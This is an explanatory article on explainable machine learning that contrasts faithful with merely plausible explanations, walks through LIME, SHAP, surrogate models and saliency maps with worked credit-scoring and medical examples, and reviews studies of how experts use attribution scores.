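# Quasi-explanations of machine learning models and how to counter them

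## What is a quasi-explanation?

A quasi-explanation is something that appears to explain a machine learning model's output but does not. Some look convincing but describe the model wrongly. Others use terms that their recipients do not understand. The name comes from *Survey of Explainable Machine Learning with Visual and Granular Methods beyond Quasi-explanations* (Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai, 2020), a review of explainable AI, the field that tries to show people why a system produced a given output.

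Lending is one area where people need such explanations. *Managing explanations* (Bank for International Settlements (BIS), 2025) notes that financial institutions increasingly use AI in risk management and in dealing with customers, and that complex models are often difficult to explain. Suppose a bank's model estimates how likely an applicant is to default, based on her income, debts and payment record. The estimate is above the bank's limit, so the bank refuses the loan, and she asks why.

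The bank could answer in several ways. It could tell her that her income was £30,000 and that she would have received the loan with £45,000, an example from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017). It could give her a chart with a number beside each item in her application. It could blame her unstable employment, although the model does not use employment stability, a case from *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025). Or it could print out the intermediate values of the model's calculation. Each of these has the form of an answer, but whether it explains the refusal depends on how the bank produced it and what the applicant can do with it.

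### Black boxes and the explanations people add to them

A model of this kind is a function that takes a set of input features (here income, debts and payment record) and returns an output. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or if its owner keeps it secret. Deep neural networks, which pass their input through many layers of simple calculations, usually count as too complicated.

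An interpretable model, by contrast, has a structure that people can read, such as a short list of rules or a small decision tree. Rudin doubts that any single definition can cover every field, but interpretable models are usually constrained in form. A common constraint is a limit on the number of variables, since people can handle only seven items at once, give or take two. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) describe such models as their own explanations in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

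Explaining a black box requires a separate procedure after training, which produces what researchers call a post hoc explanation. Many of these procedures submit chosen inputs to the model and record its outputs, so they need no knowledge of its internals. An explanation can be local, covering one decision or a few, or global, covering the whole model. Martens and colleagues find it ironic that this approach responds to the complexity of one technical system by adding another.

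Such explanations are about the model and only indirectly about the world. Martens and colleagues distinguish the question "Why did the system deny me credit?" from "Why am I not credit-worthy?" A correct answer to one may be a poor answer to the other. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a person who trusts someone for being a Capricorn. The star sign explains the trust but has no bearing on whether the trust is wise. Similarly, an accurate explanation of a credit refusal may show that the model relies on a terrible reason.

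The £45,000 answer is a counterfactual explanation, which states what change to the input would have changed the output if everything else had stayed the same. It describes how the decision depends on outside facts, and a bank can give it without explaining the model's internal calculation. Wachter and colleagues are mainly interested in the smallest sufficient change. However, several counterfactuals can be true of a single refusal. A higher income might have been enough, or lower debts, or a modest improvement in both. The smallest change may also be one the applicant cannot make, so Wachter and colleagues often prefer a varied set of counterfactuals.

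The chart of numbers is a feature attribution, which gives each feature a score for its part in one output. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) distinguish attribution from explanation, a broader category that also includes rules and counterfactuals, and from interpretability, a property of a model. When the input is an image, the features are pixels and the scores form a heatmap, or saliency map. Rudin gives an example in which the maps of evidence for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked essentially the same for one photograph of a dog. A viewer could learn from the maps which part of the picture the network used, but not how the network used it.

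A surrogate model is a simpler model trained to imitate a complex one and then used to explain it. The bank might train a small decision tree on its network's outputs and quote the branch that covers the applicant. Rudin points out that if the tree and the network agree in 90 per cent of cases, the explanation is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and the applicant cannot tell which group she is in. Agreement on outputs is also weaker evidence for the explanation than it appears, because a surrogate can match a model's decisions almost perfectly while using completely different features.

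Language models have led to new forms of explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) examines highlighted input words, free-text rationales, and chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out steps before its answer. A self-explanation is a language model's account of its own answer.

### How LIME and SHAP arrive at their scores

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is one of two feature attribution methods that come up throughout the literature. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced it. LIME builds a surrogate model that has to match the original model only near one input.

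The method first redescribes the input as a list of parts that are either present or absent, such as the words of a text or patches of an image. It then makes many altered copies by switching off random parts, and runs the black box on every copy. Copies that resemble the original receive more weight. Finally it fits a linear model g, a weighted sum of the parts, to the outputs of the black box f, choosing the weights that minimise

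Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z′)]², where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

Here x is the original input, z is an altered copy, z′ is the same copy written as a list of present and absent parts, and D measures the distance between x and z. The constant σ sets how quickly a copy's weight falls with distance. The explanation is the set of non-zero weights given to the parts, and a cap on their number keeps it short.

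One test by Ribeiro and colleagues shows that a good explanation can reveal a flaw that isn't apparent from a model's accuracy. A classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was right on 94 per cent of messages held back from training. For one message, LIME's list of the words that most influenced the classification included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those belonged to the atheism class.

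"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, describes two ways the method can fail. If the black box is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no linear model that describes it well. The parts of the input chosen for the explanation may also be unable to express the real reason. For example, a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" responds to a property of the whole picture, which a list of present and absent patches cannot express.

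SHAP, or SHapley Additive exPlanations, comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who have earned it together. The features are the players and the model's output is the payoff. Write F for the set of all features and v(S) for the output when only the features in the set S are known. The score of feature i is then

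φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the difference that feature i makes when it joins S. The first is the share of all possible orders of arrival in which exactly the members of S come before i. The score is therefore feature i's average contribution over all orders.

Suppose a model estimates the risk of default from two features, income and debts. Its output is 0.2 when neither feature is known, 0.5 with income alone, 0.3 with debts alone and 0.8 with both. If income is added first, it raises the output by 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. If it is added second, it raises the output by 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Its score is the average, 0.4. Debts add 0.1 when they come first and 0.3 when they come second, so their score is 0.2. The two scores sum to 0.6, which is the difference between 0.8 and 0.2.

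On their own, income adds 0.3 and debts add 0.1. The remaining 0.2 arises only from the combination of this income with these debts, and the formula splits it evenly between the two features. An applicant who reads "income 0.4, debts 0.2" cannot tell that a third of the total came from the combination.

Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley scores are the only additive scores with three properties. First, the starting value and the scores must add up to the model's output. Second, a missing feature must score zero. Third, if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, that feature's score must not fall. LIME also produces additive scores, but with its usual settings it violates the first or third property.

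The proof shows how to divide the payoff, but the analyst still has to define the payoff. Most models cannot run without a value for income, so the analyst has to average over substitute values. These could come from all applicants, or only from applicants with similar debts. The two choices give the same scores when the features are statistically independent, and different scores otherwise. If switching from one to the other changed only the debts-alone output, from 0.3 to 0.4, the scores above would become 0.35 and 0.25, even though the model and the applicant stayed the same. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that a ranking of features means little unless those assumptions are stated with it.

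### Explained, explainable and quasi-explainable

Kovalerchuk and colleagues call a model explained if an expert in the field accepts it based on both evidence that it is accurate enough and knowledge of the field that goes beyond the dataset. A model is merely explainable if the expert understands what it says and how to apply it to new cases, but does not yet regard it as consistent with that knowledge. Their example is a rule that puts a case in class 1 when three measurements cross certain thresholds. If the measurements mean something in the field, an expert can follow the rule without knowing why it should work. Science often passes through this stage, and they mention Kepler's laws, which described the motion of the planets before a theory explained it.

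A model is quasi-explainable if the statements that explain it contain terms foreign to the field where it is used. The authors' examples are distances, weights and hidden layers (the intermediate stages of a neural network). This narrow sense of the word depends on the audience, since a printout of hidden-layer values may be just what a bank's data scientist needs. The authors apply a strict standard, which many linear models and image heatmaps fail, though other researchers often treat these as understandable. They regard quasi-explanations as a stage on the way to something better, and do not want people to stop building models that have only quasi-explanations.

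The same survey also uses the word for a different failure. Suppose an analyst generates a set of inputs, records a neural network's outputs and fits a decision tree to the pairs. If a new case resembles nothing in that set, neither the tree's prediction nor its explanation will represent the network, and Kovalerchuk and colleagues warn that the result can be a quasi-explanation. Every branch of the tree may use familiar terms, such as income and debts, and the explanation can still misdescribe the network. The broad sense of the word comes from this use and covers any explanation that looks convincing but misdescribes the model. Most researchers would call such an explanation unfaithful or misleading.

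If the definition requires the expert's approval, it excludes some useful explanations. LIME's list for the newsgroup classifier was in plain words and exposed a real defect. An expert who read it would reject the classifier, so under this definition the classifier would not count as explained.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

People's approval of an explanation differs from its accuracy often enough that the two need separate names. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to people and "faithfulness" for how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. An explanation can have either without the other. The paper's example is a separate text generator that learns from human-written explanations and then supplies reasons for another model's decisions. The generator is trained to give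 reasons that sound like human ones, but nothing in the setup makes those reasons match how the other model reached its decisions.

People cannot judge faithfulness by inspection either. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if they already understood the model, they would not need the explanation. An explanation can also measurably help users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights, reject the odd ones and make better decisions, even though every highlight misrepresented what had influenced the model's output. Sun therefore treats utility, meaning whether an explanation helps a person reach a goal, as a third quality alongside faithfulness and plausibility.

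Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. A post hoc explanation simplifies the model, so it will differ from the model on some inputs. Rudin argues that a completely faithful explanation would equal the model and make it unnecessary. If every difference counted as misdescription, nearly all post hoc explanations would be quasi-explanations in the broad sense, and the term would not be useful for distinguishing between them. Jacovi and Goldberg instead call for ways to judge when an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a given task or range of inputs. On that view, the £45,000 answer can be faithful about the one dependence it describes even if it omits most of the model.

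Being plausible is slightly different from being in the user's terms. A technical chart can impress a loan officer who cannot read it, and a plainly worded reason can strike her as absurd. The narrow sense depends on whether she understands the terms. Phillips and colleagues make a similar distinction between two of their principles. "Meaningful" requires that the intended recipient understand the explanation, and "Explanation Accuracy" requires that it correctly reflect how the system produced its output. They separate both from decision accuracy, since a system can correctly explain how it reached a wrong decision.

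The narrow and broad senses give four possible cases, here for a loan officer who has to understand the refusal before she can pass it on:

| | In the terms of lending | In terms foreign to lending |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | "With an income of £45,000 and nothing else changed, we would have approved the loan." The model does approve the altered application. Not a quasi-explanation. | A complete printout of the network's weights and hidden-layer values for this application. Quasi-explanation in the narrow sense. |
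| **Unfaithful** | "Your employment is too unstable." The model has no input about employment. Quasi-explanation in the broad sense. | The coefficients of a linear surrogate built on mathematically transformed features, which gets this applicant's case wrong. Quasi-explanation in both senses. |

The printout is completely faithful because it is the calculation itself, but the loan officer cannot use it. The remark about employment is easy for her and the applicant to understand, but it does not reflect the calculation faithfully. The applicant may spend a year in a steady job because of it and still be refused when they reapply.

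Fixing one defect does not fix the other, and may make it worse. Translating the surrogate's coefficients into everyday language would make them easier to understand, but the explanation would still be false. Rewriting the printout in lending terms means leaving most of it out. Phillips and colleagues note that a brief explanation may be easy to understand without fully describing the system, while a detailed one may be accurate but too hard for its audience to follow.

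### Seven ways for an explanation to be bad

Explanations can also go wrong in other ways. Martens and colleagues hold that no explanation is good for everyone, because its quality depends on who receives it, for what purpose and in what setting. They list seven root causes of harm from bad explanations and illustrate each with an example from credit scoring. The right-hand column of the table below groups these causes by the two senses of quasi-explanation.

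| Root cause | Example from Martens and colleagues | Quasi-explanation? |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful | The explanation cites employment stability, which the model does not use. | Yes, broad sense |
| Incoherent | A lay applicant receives SHAP scores as the reason for her refusal. | Yes, narrow sense |
| Unstable | Two SHAP runs with different random seeds give different sets of important features. | Broad sense, if the bank presents one run as the reason |
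| Cherry-picked | The bank offers a counterfactual about income, job tenure and loan size, and withholds a simpler one about gender. | Broad sense, by omission |
| Irrelevant | The explanation cites every available feature, though most had no effect. | Broad sense, if the list implies that all of them mattered |
| Revealing | A counterfactual gives away the bank's income threshold. | No |
| Unnecessary | The applicant receives the 100 most important features, when $200 more income would have changed the decision. | No |

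Shapley values can be unstable because software estimates them from a random sample of feature sets. Calculating them exactly would require the model's output for every possible set, and the number of sets doubles with each added feature. Two samples can rank different features highest for the same applicant and model, in which case at least one ranking is wrong about which features matter most.

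Cherry-picking is harder to classify because every statement can be faithful to the model while the overall impression is not. In the example, a higher income, a longer job tenure and a smaller loan would together have brought approval. The model would also have approved the same application from a man. An applicant who hears only the first fact will believe that her finances decided the outcome, and checking each of the bank's statements separately would find no error.

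Martens and colleagues use "incoherent" for explanations that contain foreign terms and also for those that conflict with the user's own understanding without making clear why. Such a conflict alone does not make something a quasi-explanation, because a faithful account of a badly trained model ought to surprise an expert.

Revealing and unnecessary explanations have a different kind of fault. A counterfactual can reveal the bank's threshold only if it is accurate, so the harm comes from its accuracy. The list of 100 features may be entirely correct, but one sentence about income would have served the applicant better. If she cannot read SHAP scores, the list is also a quasi-explanation in the narrow sense.

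## When does an explanation mean nothing to the person who receives it?

Few people would dispute that hidden-layer values are foreign to lending or medicine, and that an explanation using them is therefore a quasi-explanation in the narrow sense. Kovalerchuk and colleagues also apply this foreign-terms criterion to linear models, which are weighted sums of inputs. This is much more contentious, because many researchers consider linear models the easiest kind to interpret.

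### The case against weighted sums

Kovalerchuk and colleagues think people can interpret a weighted sum fairly easily only if all the inputs measure the same thing, such as temperature at successive times. Medical data usually mix different measurements, such as blood pressure, cholesterol and temperature. Nothing in medicine corresponds to blood pressure plus temperature, so they regard an explanation that relies on such a sum as a quasi-explanation at best. A sum may be hard to interpret even when its inputs share a unit. For example, it is unclear what a weighted sum of systolic pressure (while the heart pumps) and diastolic pressure (between beats) would describe.

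Huber, Kovalerchuk and Recaido (2023), in *Visual Knowledge Discovery with General Line Coordinates*, illustrate the problem with an invented test for cancer. The rule adds 0.3 times a tumour's size in square millimetres, 0.4 times a measure of its shape and 0.5 times its percentage growth since the last test. If the total exceeds 10, the diagnosis is cancer. They ask whether anybody would have surgery on this basis, even if the rule were 100 per cent accurate on the available data. A patient could check the arithmetic and still not know why these three products should be added together. They argue that simplicity doesn't help, because a model based on a spurious pattern can be as simple as one based on a real pattern.

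The weights cause a separate problem. Suppose a model sorts objects by length and mass, and puts an object in class 1 if its score is above zero:

score = 0.5 × length in decimetres + mass in kilograms − 10.

Mass has a weight of 1, twice the weight of length, so mass looks more important. If the analyst switches to metres, the weight of length has to be ten times larger:

score = 5 × length in metres + mass in kilograms − 10.

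Now length looks five times as important as mass, but the model has not changed. Every object keeps its score. For example, an object that is 12 decimetres long and has a mass of 7 kilograms scores 6 + 7 − 10 = 3 under either formula. Kovalerchuk and colleagues show the same reversal on a graph, where the slope of the line between the classes changes with the unit. In the cancer rule, switching from square millimetres to square centimetres would raise the weight of size from 0.3 to 30.

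### Why the sum is well defined

The usual reply is that weights have units too. In the first formula, the weight of length is 0.5 points per decimetre, so multiplying it by a length in decimetres gives points. Multiplying the weight of mass by a mass also gives points, so the model adds points to points. Huber and colleagues compare weighted sums to adding three apples and four oranges, which requires a common category such as fruit. A shopping bill can add apples and oranges because it adds their prices.

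In *Explainable Linear and Generalized Linear Models by the Predictions Plot*, Rousseeuw (2024) uses this fact to compare inputs. He agrees that the input with the largest weight may not be the most influential. His method subtracts each input's average, multiplies the difference by the weight, and calculates the standard deviation of the resulting term across the dataset (its typical distance from the average). This standard deviation does not depend on the input's unit. If lengths in the example have a standard deviation of 4 decimetres, the length term has one of 0.5 × 4 = 2 points. In metres the calculation is 5 × 0.4, which is also 2. If masses have a standard deviation of 3 kilograms, the mass term has one of 3 points, so mass has the larger effect whether length is in decimetres or metres.

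The same terms can explain a single decision. Rousseeuw fits a model to 1,000 German loan applications and plots the terms for a young man who wants a large, long-term loan. Many of his terms are below average, and his predicted chance of success is only 48 per cent. Rousseeuw suggests that a bank could use such a graph to explain a refusal to the client. *Transferable XAI* (2026) likewise treats linear explanations as accessible to lay users, but warns that the constant, such as the −10 above, can confuse them. Measuring each input from its average removes the constant.

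Doctors also use additive scores. A nomogram is a chart on which a doctor reads off points for each of a patient's measurements, adds them up and looks up the corresponding probability. One nomogram, for predicting whether patients will need a blood transfusion around the time of a hip replacement, includes both body temperature and systolic blood pressure in the sum. However, Rousseeuw notes that nomograms are meant for computation, not interpretation. A doctor may rely on one because it predicts well, without regarding the sum as an explanation.

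### What remains of the criticism

Raw weights cannot be ranked when the inputs have different units. Rousseeuw's method fixes this, but its results depend on the dataset as well as the model. If another collection of objects had lengths with a standard deviation of 8 decimetres, the length term would have a standard deviation of 4 points and would rank above mass, even though the formula would be the same.

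An alternative is to ask an expert how large a difference must be to matter. Kovalerchuk and colleagues suggest this for the rules they would convert linear models into. They compare a range of 10 metres with a range of 50 kilograms. If the smallest differences that matter are 2 metres and 5 kilograms, the ranges contain 5 and 10 meaningful steps. If the smallest mass difference that matters is 25 kilograms, the second range contains only 2 steps. The ranking again depends on a choice of scale, but the expert can justify this choice from knowledge of the field.

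Correlated inputs are harder to handle. Huber and colleagues object that correlation makes weights confusing even when the inputs share a scale, and an experiment by Rousseeuw supports them. He replaced two inputs in the loan model, the duration in months and the number of clients responsible for repayment, with their sum and their difference. The predictions stayed the same, but the two new inputs were almost perfectly correlated. Their terms varied more than the total prediction did because they partly cancelled each other out, so anyone ranking the terms by size would have greatly overestimated the importance of both.

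A clinician may also understand a sum and still have no reason to accept it. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) distinguishes whether an explanation is faithful to the model from whether people find it plausible. The weights of a linear model describe it completely, so they are faithful if suitably normalised, but a non-expert may not find them plausible. The complaint about linear models therefore concerns only the narrow sense of quasi-explanation. It also matters whether the total means something in the field. A doctor can compare a predicted probability of survival with what she knows about similar patients, but "more than 10 points" in the cancer rule has no meaning outside the rule.

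### The boat and the mortality score

Kovalerchuk and colleagues make a similar criticism of heatmaps. In one example, a neural network recognises a boat in a photograph, and the heatmap highlights the pixels that show the mast. A viewer who knows what a mast is can see why these pixels suggest a boat, but the concept of a mast comes from the viewer, not the heatmap. They call this explaining one black box with another, because the viewer receives an unexplained label and an unexplained set of pixels. Highlighted pixels explain nothing to a radiologist who cannot match them to a concept such as a tumour.

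This stretches the foreign-terms criterion, since a highlighted mast contains no terms at all. Kovalerchuk and colleagues also object that the procedure behind many heatmaps, which traces gradients backwards through the network, is foreign to radiology. It is, but an unfamiliar procedure is a problem mainly when there is no separate evidence that its results are right. Doctors can use a thermometer without knowing how it works, provided that somebody has shown it to be accurate.

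Viewers are good at supplying the missing concept. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) tested this with 43 people and 150 images of different kinds of object. Participants had to guess the object from only the parts of the image that a heatmap or similar method had left visible. They were right 91.7 per cent of the time with Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method, and 89.7 per cent with the paper's own method. This shows that people could recognise what was in the selected regions, but not that the network relied on the same things. The paper uses separate measures for faithfulness.

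The other example comes from TreeExplainer, a version of SHAP for models built from decision trees. It breaks down a predicted mortality rate of 4 into contributions from four named features: 2.5 + 0.5 + 3 − 2 = 4. Kovalerchuk and colleagues argue that this explanation is a black box, like the prediction itself, because a user who receives only these numbers does not know why they are right, what they mean in medicine or why it makes sense to add them.

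Adding SHAP scores makes sense for the same reason as in a linear model, because each score is in the units of the output. However, *Cardiotoxicity of Anthracyclines and HER2‐Targeted Therapies*, a medical review, explains that a feature with a high SHAP value influences the model but need not cause the outcome. If the 3 belonged to blood pressure, lowering the patient's blood pressure would not necessarily reduce her risk. A doctor would also need to know the starting value to which the contributions are added, which the sum does not show.

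### Should an explanation have to match what experts think?

Kovalerchuk and colleagues propose evaluating heatmap methods by comparing the highlighted features with human expertise and intuition. If the two cannot be matched for a given problem, the method has failed. They illustrate this with three heatmaps for a handwritten 3. One is random, one covers the whole digit, and one marks the parts that distinguish a 3 from an 8 or a 9. They prefer the last because it fits what people know about the digits, though they add the same pixels would be less useful for telling a 3 from a 2.

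However, this test measures plausibility. Suppose a network has learned to detect pneumonia from a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray. A faithful heatmap would highlight the label, but a radiologist would find no sign of disease there, so the method would fail the test. A heatmap that highlighted the lungs would pass, even if the network had ignored them.

Elsewhere in their survey, Kovalerchuk and colleagues discuss networks that behave like this, giving right answers for the wrong reasons, and a technique in which people inspect the heatmaps and correct the network. The technique works only if a heatmap can differ from what the person inspecting it expects. LIME's list for the newsgroup classifier was useful for the same reason.

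There are still arguments for asking experts. Martens and colleagues define a good explanation as one that fits the recipient's mental model, meaning the beliefs and knowledge a person uses to understand and predict something. An explanation unrelated to anything the recipient knows is unlikely to help. But Martens and colleagues also warn that a doctor may follow flawed advice because the explanation fits her mental model, even though the AI model doesn't.

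*Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) argues that a method that scores the parts of a prompt should give low scores to irrelevant parts, but that passing this check does not prove its other scores are correct. The researchers therefore asked software practitioners whether the scores in six examples matched their own understanding. The answers help show whether the scores are useful, but not whether they are correct, because practitioners know only which parts of a prompt should matter, not which parts affected the model's output.

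Studies nevertheless often count agreement with what experts expect in an explanation's favour. *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* had five clinicians rate SHAP explanations, and notes that the prominence of weight regain, body mass index and a measure of blood sugar fits clinical experience. This fit could arise because the model is sensible and the scores are faithful, but it would look the same if the model relied on something else and the scores happened to resemble what doctors expect. The paper treats the rankings only as hypotheses.

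An expert's disagreement can therefore point to a fault in either the model or the explanation, and researchers need separate evidence about one of them to tell which. If they have already shown that the heatmap is faithful, the radiologist's objection to the label reveals a flaw in the network. If they know that the network uses the lungs, the same objection counts against the heatmap. Researchers can reasonably use expert agreement to judge a model once other evidence supports the explanation's faithfulness, but agreement is poor evidence of faithfulness itself.

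### Can experts use attribution scores?

Experts sometimes prefer SHAP scores to rules in the language of their field, which suggests that terms from outside their field do not make an explanation useless. For *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 15 professionals who treat heart patients, most of them cardiologists, and showed them three explanations of one prediction that a patient's heart failure would worsen. Twelve ranked the SHAP chart first. Ten ranked Anchors last. Anchors gives a rule in terms of laboratory values, and participants often considered its content self-evident.

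However, seven of the 15 were unsure at some point what the SHAP values meant. One cardiologist said, "I have to admit, I don't know what a SHAP value is." A brief explanation cleared up the initial confusion about labels and units, which suggests that people can learn an unfamiliar term quickly. The group may also have preferred SHAP partly because it matched their own clinical reasoning. Ten participants said that it did, compared with eight for the counterfactuals and four for the rule, and the group ranked the methods in the same order.

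Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, obtained similar results from 39 nurses and physicians. On a scale from −2 to 2, participants rated their understanding of attribution scores at 0.88 on average, against 0.67 for counterfactuals and 0.66 for rules. In a questionnaire at the end, they rated attribution scores and rules almost equally, at 0.85 and 0.82. The attribution scores were not in everyday medical terms. One indicated that a patient's oxygen setting had raised the predicted risk by 4.5 standard deviations more than the average for all other features and times. Participants said they understood such explanations, but Brown and colleagues did not test whether they could interpret them correctly.

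Other studies also leave understanding untested. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* reports that 82 of 156 nurses regularly looked at SHAP explanations of their rosters, but it did not check whether they read the rankings correctly. Asking people how useful they find explanations is a weak substitute for such a check. In an experiment with 86 intensive care doctors, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* found no correlation between how useful the doctors said the explanations were and whether these influenced their prescriptions.

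Presentation also complicates comparisons between explanation methods. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with a simpler attribution method among medical students and the general public. Participants said they understood the simpler method better, but much of the difference came from a preference for text over charts. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), clinicians accepted a system's advice more readily when it came with a clinical explanation than with SHAP alone. Neither result shows that people understood the model better.

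Experts outside medicine report trouble interpreting feature importance scores. Participants in *XALIGN* (2026) could see which features were important, but found it harder to work out why the model made a particular prediction, partly because features interact. A meteorology data expert who knew less about explanation methods also struggled to connect the scores with rules extracted from the model. In *Reducing Labeling Effort in Architecture Technical Debt Detection* (2026), ten software experts rated SHAP more informative than LIME, but many found SHAP harder to interpret.

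Kovalerchuk and colleagues cite a definition that would allow a more direct test. It defines a program's comprehensibility as how accurately people can use it to classify new cases after studying it briefly and putting it away. For SHAP, this would mean showing clinicians some charts and asking them to predict the model's output for other patients. The test would measure whether people can use an explanation, but not whether they accept it. A surgeon who memorised three weights and a threshold could pass the test for the cancer rule and still see no reason to operate.

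## Why can an explanation look right and still misdescribe the model?

A quasi-explanation in the broad sense can be unintentional. An analyst can apply a standard method correctly and get a result that depends more on the input or the training data than on the model.

### The input can show through

Many heatmap methods start from the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. Some then multiply each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. This tends to make the map less diffuse, but some of the added sharpness comes from the image itself.

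Three neighbouring pixels in a picture of a white digit on a black background have values 0, 1 and 0, so only the middle pixel belongs to the digit. If the gradients are 0.7, 0.2 and −0.9, multiplying them by the pixel values gives 0, 0.2 and 0. The network is most sensitive to the two background pixels, but the heatmap shows only the digit. A network with different gradients, say −0.4, −0.6 and 0.3, would give products of 0, −0.6 and 0. If the heatmap shows only the size of each product, it highlights the same pixel for both networks.

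Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that multiplying the gradient by the input image gives a result dominated by the image, especially when most of its pixels are zero, as in pictures of handwritten digits. Integrated gradients, a popular method, has the same weakness. It averages the gradient over a series of images between a baseline, often all black, and the actual image, then multiplies that average by the difference between the actual image and the baseline. With both methods, the outline of a bird stayed visible even after the researchers replaced many of the network's learned weights with random ones.

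Multiplying by the input makes sense for a weighted sum, where each feature adds its weight times its value to the total and a black pixel adds nothing. But it is a mistake to conclude from a crisp digit in the map that the network has learned the digit's shape.

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested how much heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In one version, 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats had a translucent watermark, so the watermark was a useful clue. In another, half the dogs and half the cats had it, which made it useless. The last had no watermarks.

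The networks did learn different things. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, networks trained with the useful watermark scored 0.92 on similar photographs, but only 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the animal. Networks trained with the useless watermark scored 0.89 on both sets. If heatmaps showed what a network had learned, the watermark should have stood out mainly for the networks that relied on it, but with all five methods tested, it stood out for every network. The presence of a watermark in the test photograph explained more than 45 per cent of the variation in how much importance its area received, while whether the watermark had been a useful clue in training explained at most 3 per cent.

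Earlier researchers used a heatmap method to find that a classifier of horses and cars relied on a photographer's watermark. Clark and colleagues cast doubt on this well-known result by testing the same method with the same settings, which highlighted watermarks whether or not the model relied on them. The original classifier may well have relied on the watermark, but the heatmap is weak evidence that it did. However, Clark and colleagues' measure ignores whether each score is positive or negative. Adebayo and colleagues found that randomizing a network scrambles the signs of the scores but leaves the outline visible, so the signs may carry information about the network that the sizes alone do not.

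### A surrogate can match the outputs for the wrong reasons

Suppose a bank's network approves anyone who earns more than £30,000, unless they owe more than £50,000. An analyst fits a surrogate to the network's decisions on 1,000 past applications, none from anyone who owed more than £50,000. The surrogate's rule is "approve if income is above £30,000", and it agrees with the network in all 1,000 cases. The next applicant earns £40,000 and owes £60,000. The network rejects her, and the surrogate cannot explain why, because its rule would approve her.

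A surrogate can also use a feature that the model does not. Suppose a risk score depends only on age, with 9 points at age 20 and 3 points at both 30 and 40. In the available data, everyone aged 20 or 40 lives in the east of a city, and everyone aged 30 lives in the west. An analyst who does not know how the score works fits a linear surrogate:

score = 12 − 0.3 × age, plus 3 for anyone who lives in the east.

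This gives 12 − 6 + 3 = 9 at age 20, 12 − 9 = 3 at age 30 and 12 − 12 + 3 = 3 at age 40. Every score matches, but an eastern resident who read the formula would conclude that her address had added 3 points to her score. The address term is there only because the real relationship with age is not a straight line. The analyst could expose the error by asking for the score of a 30-year-old in the east. The real score is 3, but the surrogate predicts 6.

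Rudin describes a dispute of this kind over COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use in parole and bail decisions to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS scores with race as an input, then accused COMPAS of depending on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be non-linear and may not depend on race beyond race's correlation with age and criminal history. If so, the race term could have made up for a curve that the linear model could not fit, as the address does above.

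Rudin argues only that a race term in the surrogate does not show that COMPAS itself has one. She suggests calling such results "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. COMPAS could still be unfair, since its scores could differ between racial groups because of age and criminal history. Outsiders cannot look up what it uses because the tool is secret.

### A true statement about the model can be false about the world

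People can also misread an exact description of a model. The clearest example involves a suppressor variable, a feature that has no relationship with the outcome but still improves predictions because the model can use it to remove noise from another feature.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give a minimal case. The outcome z is either 1 or −1. The first feature is the outcome plus some noise, x₁ = z + η, and the second is the noise alone, x₂ = η. A model that subtracts the second from the first is always right, because x₁ − x₂ = z + η − η = z. Four cases show how this works:

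| Outcome z | Noise η | x₁ | x₂ | Model output x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| −1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 |

Each value of x₂ occurs equally often with both outcomes, so x₂ alone predicts the outcome no better than guessing. Yet the model's weights are 1 and −1, so the two features look equally important. Rousseeuw's method of comparing the terms' standard deviations does not solve the problem. If the noise has a standard deviation of 3, those of the two terms are about 3.2 and 3, so the features still look almost equally important.

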